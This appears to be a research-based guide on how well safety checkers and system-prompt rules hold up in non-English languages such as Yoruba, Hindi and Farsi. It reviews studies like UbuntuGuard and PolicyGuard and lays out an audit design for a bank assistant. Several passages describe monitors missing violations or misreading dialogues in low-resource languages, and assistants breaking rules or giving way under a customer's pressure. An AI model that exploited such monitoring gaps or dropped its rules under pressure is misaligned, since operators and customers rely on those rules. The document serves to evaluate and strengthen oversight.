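### Policies and dialogues in ten African languages

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested English policies on conversations in African languages, including Yoruba. They started from questions written to provoke bad answers, which 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, had produced for a Google project. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B then wrote pairs of short dialogues, with the assistant following every rule in one dialogue and breaking at least one rule in the other. The researchers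 used Google Translate to translate the policies and dialogues into the African languages.

In one example, a user asks whether to become a pastor in Nigeria after hearing that pastors are rich. The policy forbids presenting the job as a path to quick wealth. The assistant gives mostly sober advice but breaks this rule by adding that starting a ministry "can be a lucrative venture if done correctly". Like a fund recommendation from the bank's assistant, the remark is harmless by most general standards, so a checker needs the policy to identify it as a violation.

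The researchers tested eight specialised checkers and seven general-purpose models in three conditions: everything in English, an English policy with an African-language dialogue, and both in the African language. Five of the checkers apply fixed categories, but the other three and all the general-purpose models can judge a dialogue by the policy they receive.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged conversations that break the policy, and recall (*R*) is the share of violations that the checker flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If 100 of 200 conversations break the bank's rule and a checker flags 80, 72 of them correctly, its precision is 90%, its recall is 72% and its F1 score is 80.

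| Model | Applies a supplied policy | All English | English policy, African-language dialogue | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | Yes | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Yes | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 8B | Yes | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Yes | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
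| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | No | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | No | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The ten models that can apply a supplied policy averaged 95.7 in English, 79.3 with an English policy and an African-language dialogue, and 71.7 with both translated. Most of the drop came with translating the dialogue, whose language an operator can't control. The English test had 2,449 items and the African-language tests had 2,307, but that difference is too small to explain a 16-point drop.

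An F1 score of 71.7 is also worse than it looks, because a checker that flagged every dialogue would score about 67. The researchers generated the dialogues in pairs, so about half should break their policy, which would give that checker a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. With translated policies, the average model scored only slightly above 67, and gpt-oss-safeguard 120B scored below it.

Violations are also much rarer in real use than in a balanced test. If 1% of the bank's conversations broke the rule, then in 10,000 conversations the checker with an F1 score of 80 would catch 72 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag about 790 conversations that didn't break it, so more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

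### Whether English policies work better

Eight of the ten models did better when the policy stayed in English, but this may at least partly reflect translation quality, because the policies were the part of the test that translated worst. A GPT-based scoring program rated the translations out of 100. Native speakers of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa each read 20 examples, and the researchers concluded that translations scoring above 70 preserved the meaning. They discarded any pair of policy and dialogue in which either part scored too low, which left 2,307 of 3,572 pairs and removed an eleventh language, Tumbuka.

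| Language | Average score, dialogues | Average score, policies | Pairs before filtering | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 97.0 | 93.3 | 435 | 435 |
| Ewe | 96.9 | 95.3 | 345 | 345 |
| Zulu | 96.4 | 82.9 | 344 | 318 |
| Hausa | 93.3 | 66.4 | 468 | 278 |
| Yoruba | 92.4 | 54.3 | 317 | 144 |
| Nyanja | 93.0 | 48.6 | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | 92.4 | 42.6 | 388 | 98 |

The filter removed the worst translations but kept a policy that scored 71. Llama 3.3 may therefore have fallen from 87.6 to 76.5 both because it reads African-language policies less well and because Google Translate made the rules less clear. Abdullahi and colleagues write that they also removed languages whose average score was below 70, but six of the ten languages they kept had average policy scores below 70.

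The scoring program may also have missed errors in languages it handles poorly. Ewe had the best policy scores and some of the best dialogue scores, but no Ewe speaker checked them. When the policies were in English, the models whose errors the paper reports by language misjudged 41% of Ewe dialogues and 19% of Swahili ones. Either the models handled Ewe poorly or the Ewe dialogues were worse than their scores indicate.

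Swahili gives the fairest comparison, because its translations scored well and a native speaker checked a sample. The error rate was 19% with English policies and 24% with Swahili ones, which suggests that English has a modest real advantage, at least in the best-supported of these languages. Error rates with translated policies were highest in Nyanja (44%) and Luganda (42%), as expected if poor translation causes errors, since the policy translations in both languages scored low. But the Nyanja figure comes from only 39 pairs.

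Translating the policy also changed the scores of the fixed-category checkers, raising Qwen3Guard's by 12 points and lowering Llama Guard 3's by 7, though neither model is designed to apply a supplied policy. Presumably the policy was still part of the text they received and influenced their verdicts. A difference of 7 to 12 points between the last two conditions is therefore not by itself evidence that a model understood the rules better in one language.

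I think the results are good evidence against machine-translating a checker's policy into languages like Yoruba, but much weaker evidence about a policy that a fluent speaker has translated carefully. English rules also worked better in the experiments on the assistant's system prompt when users wrote in low-resource languages, but the same uncertainty about translation quality applies.

### Errors by model and subject

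Abdullahi and colleagues argue that larger models handle African languages better and that general-purpose models consistently beat specialised checkers. Their table only partly supports these claims. DeepSeek, by far the largest model, did best with translated policies. However, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B beat the general-purpose model it was built from in both African-language conditions. With translated policies, the 120-billion-parameter versions of both models did worse than the 20-billion-parameter versions.

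The researchers suggest that intensive safety training narrowed the larger safeguard model to English patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general 120B model also scored 11 points below its smaller version. Formatting may also play a part, since a program in Mukherjee and colleagues' agent tests often failed to read this same model's tool calls, and a program that reads verdicts could have similar trouble.

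PolyGuard and CultureGuard, two checkers trained for multilingual use, missed violations most often in English. Error rates in English varied little by subject, from 5.3% for education to 6.5% for politics and government. The researchers attribute the difference to how much each subject depends on local norms. This is plausible, but a gap of about one percentage point is weak evidence for it.

### The same policy in English and Farsi

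In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, tested whether a policy's language affects a checker's verdicts. Three models answered 30 questions about seeking asylum, in English and in human-checked Farsi translations. Three checkers then judged each answer twice, once with an English policy and once with a Farsi one. The researchers, one of whom is fluent in Farsi, consider the two policies identical in meaning, so each checker's two verdicts should have matched.

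Glider, which scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by at least two points in 37% to 53% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answers. A checker based on GPT-5-nano reversed its yes-or-no verdict in roughly 10% to 20% of cases. FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, changed its score by two points or more in at most 3% of cases. But it gave nearly every set of answers an average above 4, so it may be consistent only because it is lenient.

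These results don't consistently favour English. Glider's average scores were closer to the human rater's with the English policy in five of six comparisons. GPT-5-nano flagged 29 of 180 answers with the English policy and 20 with the Farsi one, while the human rater flagged 7. Some of GPT-5-nano's reversals may also be due to chance. The researchers averaged three runs for it but didn't report how often reversals occurred between runs in the same language.

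The checkers' explanations suggest that they misread the text. Glider criticized answers for names and terms that weren't in them, and once assumed that a user was Syrian when the question mentioned no nationality. Invented details were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. GPT-5-nano also sometimes confused the user's words with the assistant's, especially in Farsi. This mistake could lead a checker to flag the bank's assistant for recommending shares because a customer had asked about them.

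### Checkers with a fixed list of harms

Fixed-category checkers can't enforce the bank's rule, but researchers have tested them in more languages. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports F1 scores for several of these checkers on two tests, one of toxic user prompts and one of model replies. "Other" is the average for languages without their own column in the original tables.

| Model | Prompts, English | Prompts, Arabic | Prompts, other | Replies, English | Replies, Arabic | Replies, other |
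|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 | 74.5 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 | 76.9 | 63.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 62.6 | 65.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 91.5 | 88.2 | 83.6 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.0 |

A checker's English score is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. On prompts, NemoGuard had the best score in English but almost the worst in Arabic, while the scores of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, both built for many languages, fell much less. The gaps were smaller on replies, which the bank would mainly be checking, though the prompt and reply tests use different material.

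Wang and Li report that their own checker averaged 97 in both tests and did worse in English than in any other language. They don't explain this pattern, which is odd for any model. Their prompt table also lists one Qwen3Guard model twice with different scores, so small differences between scores in that table are unreliable.

A checker may not need training data in every language it covers. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) started with a model that already represented 100 languages. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly the model represented them, then trained it to label text safe or unsafe in 13 languages drawn from all eight groups. The larger version averaged an F1 score of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages absent from its training data, such as Hausa and Sinhala. In a separate experiment, a version trained only on Hindi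 did about as well in Sindhi (86.1) as one trained on Sindhi (85.6).

These gaps are far smaller than those in UbuntuGuard, but the task is easier because the same 12 broad categories of harm apply to every text, whereas each UbuntuGuard dialogue comes with its own rules. The non-English training and test data were also machine-translated, so the checker may have learned to read translated text better than what people write themselves. It scored 56.8 on a test of untranslated, culturally specific material, a weakness Bansal and Mishra acknowledge.

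*SingGuard* (2026) tests a checker on many languages and, separately, on policy changes that can turn the same content into a violation. Because the tests are separate, a good score on both wouldn't show that a checker can apply a new English rule to a Yoruba reply.

### Telling the checker which words to look for

A policy can also include knowledge about a language. *PolicyGuard* uses a checker with a 106-line plain-text policy to stop programmers from sending passwords, personal data or confidential business information to a coding assistant. The researchers tested it on synthetic prompts, 60% in English, 34% in Korean and the rest in Japanese or Chinese.

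In the final test of 927 prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B stopped 96.5% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly stopped 3.0% of the harmless ones. With a one-line instruction instead of the policy, it stopped 60.1% of the sensitive prompts, so its results clearly depended on the written policy and not just on what it already treated as confidential. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same policy, stopped only 64.1% of the sensitive prompts.

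While revising the policy, the researchers added a two-line rule requiring the checker to block prompts containing Korean confidentiality markers, such as *daeoebi* ("confidential") and *migongae* ("unreleased"). They report that this rule helped more than any other addition, and conclude that a policy should list such markers for each language instead of relying on a model's general knowledge of that language.

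The remaining errors fit that conclusion. The checker missed some confidential information that had no explicit marker in languages other than Korean. It also wrongly blocked three prompts because they contained Korean words that sound like the markers but mean something else. The researchers published no scores by language. A list of markers will also help more on synthetic prompts that use them than on messages from real employees. Investment advice is harder to capture in a word list. The bank could list the Yoruba words for "shares" and "fund", but a permitted explanation of a product would use them too.

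### Which products document their languages

Published language lists show where a company claims its checker works, usually without saying how well.

| Checker | Documented languages | Can an operator add its own rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | No |
| PolyGuard | 17 | No |
| CREST | 100 | No |
| OpenGuardrails | 119 | Only a choice of harm categories and sensitivity |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, denied topics | About 100, counting script variants | Yes |
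| Microsoft custom categories | Unclear outside English | Yes |

The denied-topics feature of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, is the closest to what the bank needs because it lets an operator define topics to block, such as investment advice. In June 2025, AWS promised support for up to 60 languages in a new Standard tier (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*). Its current list, *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, is longer. For denied topics, the list shows that Amazon has tuned and tested its models in Hindi but has only tested them in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Yoruba isn't on the list, and AWS warns that its guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages.

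Language coverage also varies between filters within the product. The languages listed for the general-harm filters include Swahili but not Hausa, Igbo, Xhosa or Zulu. Word filters cover only English, French and Spanish, as does the older Classic tier for denied topics.

An operator can train a custom category in Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* by supplying examples of content to block. Microsoft's *custom categories* documentation contradicts itself about which languages the feature supports. It states that the feature works in every language supported by the company's text moderation, but its table of limits for the standard version lists "English only".

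## What operators serving international users can do

The bank can keep its English prompt for everyone, translate the prompt for each group of customers, or state every rule in both languages. For Hindi and Yoruba speakers, the evidence mildly favours English alone. Models followed English rules more reliably than Hindi ones in XIH-Bench, and results in lower-resource languages also favour English. But nobody seems to have compared an English system prompt with a carefully translated one for customers who write in Yoruba, so the evidence for them is indirect.

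### English rules, translated rules or both

A single English prompt is easier to keep up to date than a set of translations. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises developers to store each prompt in version-controlled code and test every change. If the bank has ten translated prompts and changes its rules twice a month, it needs 20 new translations a month and a fluent reader to check each one. Until a translation is checked, customers who write in that language talk to an assistant with the old rules.

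A translation can also change the rule. If the translator of "never give investment advice" picks a word for "advice" that also covers plain information, the assistant may refuse to explain the interest rate on a savings account. If "never" becomes "please avoid", a customer may more easily argue the assistant out of the rule. A product team that reads only English won't notice either error. Machine translation makes such errors more likely in languages like Yoruba, where many of UbuntuGuard's translated policies scored badly.

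Stating each rule in both English and the user's language might help a model that reads one version poorly. It also makes the prompt more than twice as long, and the two versions can stop matching when someone edits only one. An operator who tries this should add a line saying that the English version takes precedence. No published study seems to have tested bilingual system prompts, so operators would have to run their own comparison with an English-only prompt.

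I think a better compromise is an English prompt with a few examples in the customer's language. A Yoruba-speaking employee could write three messages that ask for investment advice indirectly and three that don't. Google Cloud's *Instructions*, a guide for building customer-service agents, recommends examples where a model keeps misunderstanding an instruction or the distinction is subtle. It also warns that too many examples can make an agent respond rigidly to questions it hasn't seen. The closest evidence that this works across languages comes from *PolicyGuard*, where a list of Korean confidentiality markers improved a checker rather than an assistant.

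The bank could also translate each customer's message into English before the assistant reads it, and translate the reply back. The assistant would then work entirely in English, but it would apply the rules without seeing anything the translation left out. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of practical questions from different cultures, models scored 36.40% on English translations, 8.08% lower than on the original wording. The paper suggests that translation removed cultural context. Questions about card fees probably depend less on such context than questions about family savings customs. Translating the reply back can also break a rule that the English reply followed, such as the 80-word limit.

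### What the developers recommend

Large developers give differing advice, and none of them cites a test of rule-following. Google Cloud tells developers to "always use English" for agent instructions and says agents will detect the customer's language and reply in it. *Use the AI agent with non-English languages* (2025), a help page for the small customer-support product CommSlayer, also says to write instructions in English.

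In a help article on using its models in different languages, OpenAI says they are optimised for English but recommends keeping the entire prompt in one language whenever possible. Taken literally, this would mean writing the system prompt in Yoruba for Yoruba speakers, which is the opposite of Google's advice. But the article doesn't discuss system prompts, so OpenAI may have been thinking only of single messages that mix languages.

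Anthropic's *Multilingual support* advises operators to state the response language in the system prompt. Its sample rule, which tells Claude to always answer in French, is written in English, but the page doesn't recommend a language for writing rules. If customers choose a language from a menu, the application should insert that choice into the prompt so that Claude doesn't have to infer it. Anthropic also recommends native scripts over transliteration, but operators can't make users follow this. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, so tests in Hindi should include messages written that way.

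Anthropic also publishes scores on a translated knowledge test as a percentage of each model's English score:

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

A model that answers exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English probably understands most Yoruba messages, so it is less likely to break a rule because it misunderstood the user. However, the scores don't measure whether a model follows rules. They also don't show how fast models are improving in Yoruba, because a June 2026 version of the table, in which the best Yoruba score was 80.3%, used a different translated test.

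The table is most useful for choosing between models. Moving from Opus 5.5 to the smaller Haiku 5.5 lowers the score by about 1 point in Spanish and 9 in Yoruba. An operator who switches to a smaller model to save money and tests the change only in English and Spanish could miss most of the drop.

Lists of supported languages are less informative. Google Cloud's *Google models* lists Hindi, Hausa and Igbo among the languages that all Gemini models "can understand and respond in", and a 2025 version includes Yoruba. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) tested whether models keep to a requested language in long pieces of writing, across 141 languages. All the models did well in high-resource languages but were much less reliable in low-resource ones, and broad claims of coverage did not predict whether a model was usable.

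### How long a translated prompt becomes

A translated prompt usually costs more, because tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, produce more tokens for most languages than for English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences. With OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4o and GPT-5, Hindi took 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5.01 times and Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, 13.72 times. With OpenAI's older GPT-4 tokenizer, Hindi took 4.78 times as many tokens as English, so figures from a few years ago are badly out of date for some models.

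Two recent estimates of how many tokens Yoruba needs relative to English differ, though both use the newer tokenizer. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) gives a ratio of 2.37, based on 120 short texts about programming errors. The Yoruba versions were machine translations checked only for obvious faults. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) gives 1.85, based on professional translations, but it compares tokens per word. That equals the ratio for the same content only if both languages use the same number of words. Yoruba has many short words, so 1.85 is probably too low. Zulu usually needs fewer words than English, so Somide's 2.26 for Zulu is too high as a measure of cost.

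Script alone doesn't predict the token count. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but it took more tokens than Hindi in both studies that measured it against English. For one of those studies, Somide's, the Hindi figure comes from Arimbur and colleagues. Roy and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's tone marks and underdots are part of the reason. The choice of model can matter more than the language. Amharic took 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English with OpenAI's tokenizer, but 2.47 times as many with Google's Gemma 4.

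Applied to a hypothetical English system prompt of 1,500 tokens, the ratios give these lengths:

| Language | Ratio to English | Translated prompt | English and translation together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.57 | 2,355 | 3,855 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 to 2.37 | 2,775 to 3,555 | 4,275 to 5,055 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 7,515 | 9,015 |

These differences cost little. At GPT-5's list price of $1.25 per million input tokens, which Arimbur and colleagues recorded in November 2026, 100,000 requests would cost about $107 more with the Hindi prompt than with the English one. Sending both versions would add about $294. The conversation itself also costs more in Hindi. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a GPT-4o support assistant handling 100,000 chats a month would cost 56,640 rupees in English and 89,145 in Hindi, excluding any system prompt.

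Somide's more alarming example assumes a Nigerian bank that handles a million queries a month, with 1,000 words in each query and 1,000 in each reply. The bank would pay 460 million naira a year in Yoruba and 250 million in English. An operator whose assistant answers in under 80 words would pay a small fraction of those amounts.

A stronger reason to keep the prompt short is that its length affects how reliably the model follows it. Google Cloud warns in a design guide for agents that skipped steps and other instruction-following errors get worse as instructions grow longer and more complex. A second copy of the same rules may do less harm than the same number of new instructions, because it makes the prompt longer without adding rules.

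### Rules that software can enforce

Small failure rates add up when a prompt contains several rules. If the assistant follows each of five rules 97% of the time in English and its failures are independent, it follows all five in 86% of conversations (0.97⁵). At 92% per rule in Yoruba, it follows all five in only 66%, so a 5-point gap per rule becomes a 20-point gap per conversation. Real failures tend to occur together, so the true figures are somewhat higher. If the bank moves three of the rules into software that always works, only two depend on the model, and the figures rise to 94% and 85%.

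A program can enforce an 80-word limit by counting the words in each reply and asking the model for a shorter version if there are too many. Cutting the reply off at word 80 is cruder and might remove a warning in the last sentence. Many operators instead cap the number of tokens a model may produce, which allows far fewer words in some languages than in others. By Somide's counts for OpenAI's tokenizer, a cap of 120 tokens leaves room for about 98 English words, 53 Yoruba words or 13 Amharic words. Operators can avoid this by setting a separate word or character limit for each language.

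Operators should enforce permissions in the tools the agent calls. If the function that freezes a card runs only after the bank's own system has confirmed the customer's identity, the agent can't skip that check in any language. But the check has to work for everyone, and requiring an exact name match would lock out the Korean callers whose names voice agents entered in the wrong order.

The application can attach disclosures, such as a sentence on how the bank protects deposits, as fixed text that a professional has translated once, so the model cannot shorten or reword them. The application can also identify the language of a reply and request a new reply if the language is wrong, although the bank should first check that its language detector recognises short Yoruba messages.

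The rule "Never give investment advice" can't be enforced this way, because no program can list every sentence that amounts to advice. The bank can make violations less likely by giving the assistant no fund data and letting it answer only from approved product pages. Even then, the assistant could tell a customer that people her age usually buy shares, so the rule has to stay in the prompt.

Operators could remove some instructions, including rules about tone that nobody needs. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* found that phrases about the model's role, style or behaviour were associated with lower accuracy and less consistent answers across languages, because models sometimes prioritized style over answering the question. General statements such as "You are smart and reliable" had no significant effect. The models were small, and the study didn't measure whether replies had the requested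 tone, so these findings don't justify removing every rule about tone.

### An audit in English and Yoruba

To test the ban on investment advice, the bank could prepare 200 questions, each in English and Yoruba, and run both versions with the same English system prompt. Half could start as Yoruba questions from real customers, so that the Yoruba set isn't all translated from English. If 188 of the English replies and 172 of the Yoruba replies obey the rule, the adherence rates are 94% and 86%, a gap of 8 percentage points.

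With only 200 cases, chance could have made the measured gap larger or smaller than the true one. If the two sets of replies were independent samples, an approximate 95% interval would be

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/200 + 0.86 × 0.14/200),

or about 2 to 14 points. The bank can be fairly confident that a gap exists, but not whether it is trivial or serious.

The samples aren't independent, however. Each Yoruba question has an English twin, and a question that is hard in one language is often hard in the other. A paired test takes account of this by comparing the two replies to each question. The results might look like this:

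| | Yoruba reply obeys | Yoruba reply breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **English reply obeys** | 168 | 20 |
| **English reply breaks the rule** | 4 | 8 |

The 176 questions with the same outcome in both languages don't show in which language the assistant does worse. Of the other 24, the assistant failed 20 only in Yoruba and 4 only in English. If language made no difference, these 24 would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.15% of the time (McNemar's test). Pairing the questions narrows the interval for the gap to about 3 to 13 points. The paired comparison becomes more precise when the same questions fail in both languages more often.

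Smaller gaps need many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 94% to 91% with independent samples, at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.91 × 0.09)/0.03²,

or about 1,200 cases per language. With matched questions the number depends on how far failures overlap. If 4% of questions fail in both languages, about 600 pairs are enough. With 200 cases, then, "no significant difference" is weak evidence that Yoruba speakers get equal treatment. Even a perfect score on 200 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

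OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* points out that models can also answer the same question differently each time. Running every question three times gives a steadier estimate for each one. The bank should average the three results before comparing languages, because three answers to each of 200 questions are not 600 independent cases.

People who read both languages should judge the replies, ideally with the same person judging both replies in a pair. Otherwise a strict reader of the English replies and a lenient reader of the Yoruba ones could hide a gap between the languages. A judge model can do a first pass, but Vij and colleagues concluded that human oversight remains necessary, especially when a reply is subtly harmful or gives mixed signals. An otherwise cautious answer that recommends a fund halfway through is an example of such a reply.

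Native speakers also need to check the questions. *SEATauBench* had them review between 167 and 254 items in each language, and accepted a language only if the number of major faults stayed below a limit based on the sizes of the set and the sample. The bank's 200 questions are few enough to check in full. *SEATauBench* also looked for tasks that no model solved in the translated version, which is an easy way to find items that translation might have made impossible.

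A contradiction test can reuse the same questions. After the assistant declines, the customer insists, in Yoruba in one run and in English in another. Both runs are necessary because most models in XIH-Bench had more trouble resisting pressure in English. The bank should report the share of replies that obey the rule with pressure and the share without it, because a ratio of the two would hide a low starting rate in Yoruba.

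Operators may need separate test cases for tone. hilaryan's newsletter post *One Model, Many Personalities* (2026) reports that in research Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude tended to challenge users' assumptions in English and Russian and to defer to users in Arabic. If that holds in banking, a rule such as "point out risks the customer hasn't mentioned" could fail more often in Arabic even when Claude understands the rule.

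Operators can start by closely reading the 20 questions that the assistant failed only in Yoruba. If the assistant misunderstood them, adding Yoruba examples to the prompt may help. If it understood them and gave advice anyway, a clearer rule may help more. Any fix then needs to be tested on new questions, because a prompt adjusted to those 20 will probably do better on them than on others.

The bank should repeat the audit after every model update and every change to the prompt, using the same matched set each time. With ten languages, it should also expect false alarms, because even if no language had a real gap, the chance that at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold could be as high as 40%. Testing that language again with a second set of questions would usually show whether the gap is real.

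### What live services add

No operator seems to have published adherence rates by language from its own conversations, and most public evidence from live deployments is anecdotal. In *GPT-5 ignores explicit language instructions*, a developer reports that a chatbot often answered English messages in German, although its prompt told it to reply in the language of the latest message. Much of the text the chatbot retrieved from a website was in German. GPT-5 followed language switches almost perfectly in Kim and colleagues' tests, which included no such text. A reply to a similar complaint, *Model ignores user language*, suggests putting the language rule at the end of the system prompt, after any retrieved documents. Neither developer gives a failure rate, but the bank's audit should include the documents that the live assistant would retrieve.

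Operators can find faults by regularly testing the live service in every language it offers. Callers to Washington State's Department of Licensing who pressed 2 for Spanish heard a Spanish accent instead of Spanish, according to an Associated Press headline. One caller found the same fault when she rang again later, and her video of the call drew about two million views. The department then said that its own staff had caused the error and that it had fixed it, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A monthly test call in each of the service's ten languages would have caught the error, which was unrelated to whether a model followed its instructions and would not have shown up in an audit of the prompt.

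New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) examines where language gaps appear in public-sector chatbots and describes a prototype that uses official documents to answer questions about food assistance in English and Spanish. This is similar to limiting the bank's assistant to approved product pages.

### When a language fails

Suppose the audit result stands, and the assistant breaks the investment rule in 14% of Yoruba test cases and 6% of English ones, all designed to elicit violations. If only 2% of real conversations touch on investments and the same rates apply there, 10,000 Yoruba conversations would contain about 28 violations, compared with 12 in the same number of English conversations. Withdrawing the assistant from all Yoruba speakers because of 16 extra violations would be out of proportion, since most of these users only want to know about fees or a lost card.

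A narrower restriction would fit the problem better. The assistant could keep answering Yoruba questions about accounts and cards but pass anything about savings or investments to a member of staff. If the failure concerned identity checks, the bank would instead remove only the tools that change accounts. Macha's *Language and Phrasing*, a vendor's guide, suggests a prompt that lists the permitted languages and tells the model to escalate all others, and warns against leaving the choice to the model. But the model can break an instruction to escalate too, so these restrictions should be in software where possible.

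Passing customers to staff only helps if someone who speaks Yoruba is available. For a customer with a stolen card, a two-day wait may be worse than an assistant that is right nine times in ten. Staff also break rules, so the bank could have the same readers score a sample of staff conversations before assuming that staff do better.

A checker model could review Yoruba replies before customers see them, but given the UbuntuGuard results, the operator would need to test it in Yoruba first. Newer checkers aren't always safer choices. In Wang and Li's comparison, Llama Guard 4 scored 46.8 on Arabic replies, while the older Llama Guard 3 scored 62.6.

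Telling customers that the assistant is less reliable in Yoruba is honest and easy, and the notice is more useful if it says how to reach a person. But a notice alone would be a poor response to this failure, because it doesn't prevent violations, and a customer who has never seen the bank's rules can't tell that a friendly suggestion about shares breaks one.

Sending Yoruba speakers to the English assistant can also put them at a disadvantage. In February 2026, MIT News reported on research that found leading models gave less accurate information to users with weaker English. Those models are no longer current, but a customer who struggles to describe a disputed payment in English will struggle with any model. The bank should offer English as an option, but not count it as equal service for customers who would rather use Yoruba.

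The law may limit these choices. Duties to serve customers or give them documents in a particular language vary by country and industry, and some depend on the language of the conversation. California's Civil Code, for example, requires businesses that negotiate certain consumer contracts mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean to provide a translation before the customer signs. An assistant that discusses a loan in Spanish could conceivably bring the bank under such a rule, but refusing to speak Spanish could cause other legal problems. The bank needs legal advice in each market before it adds or withdraws a language.
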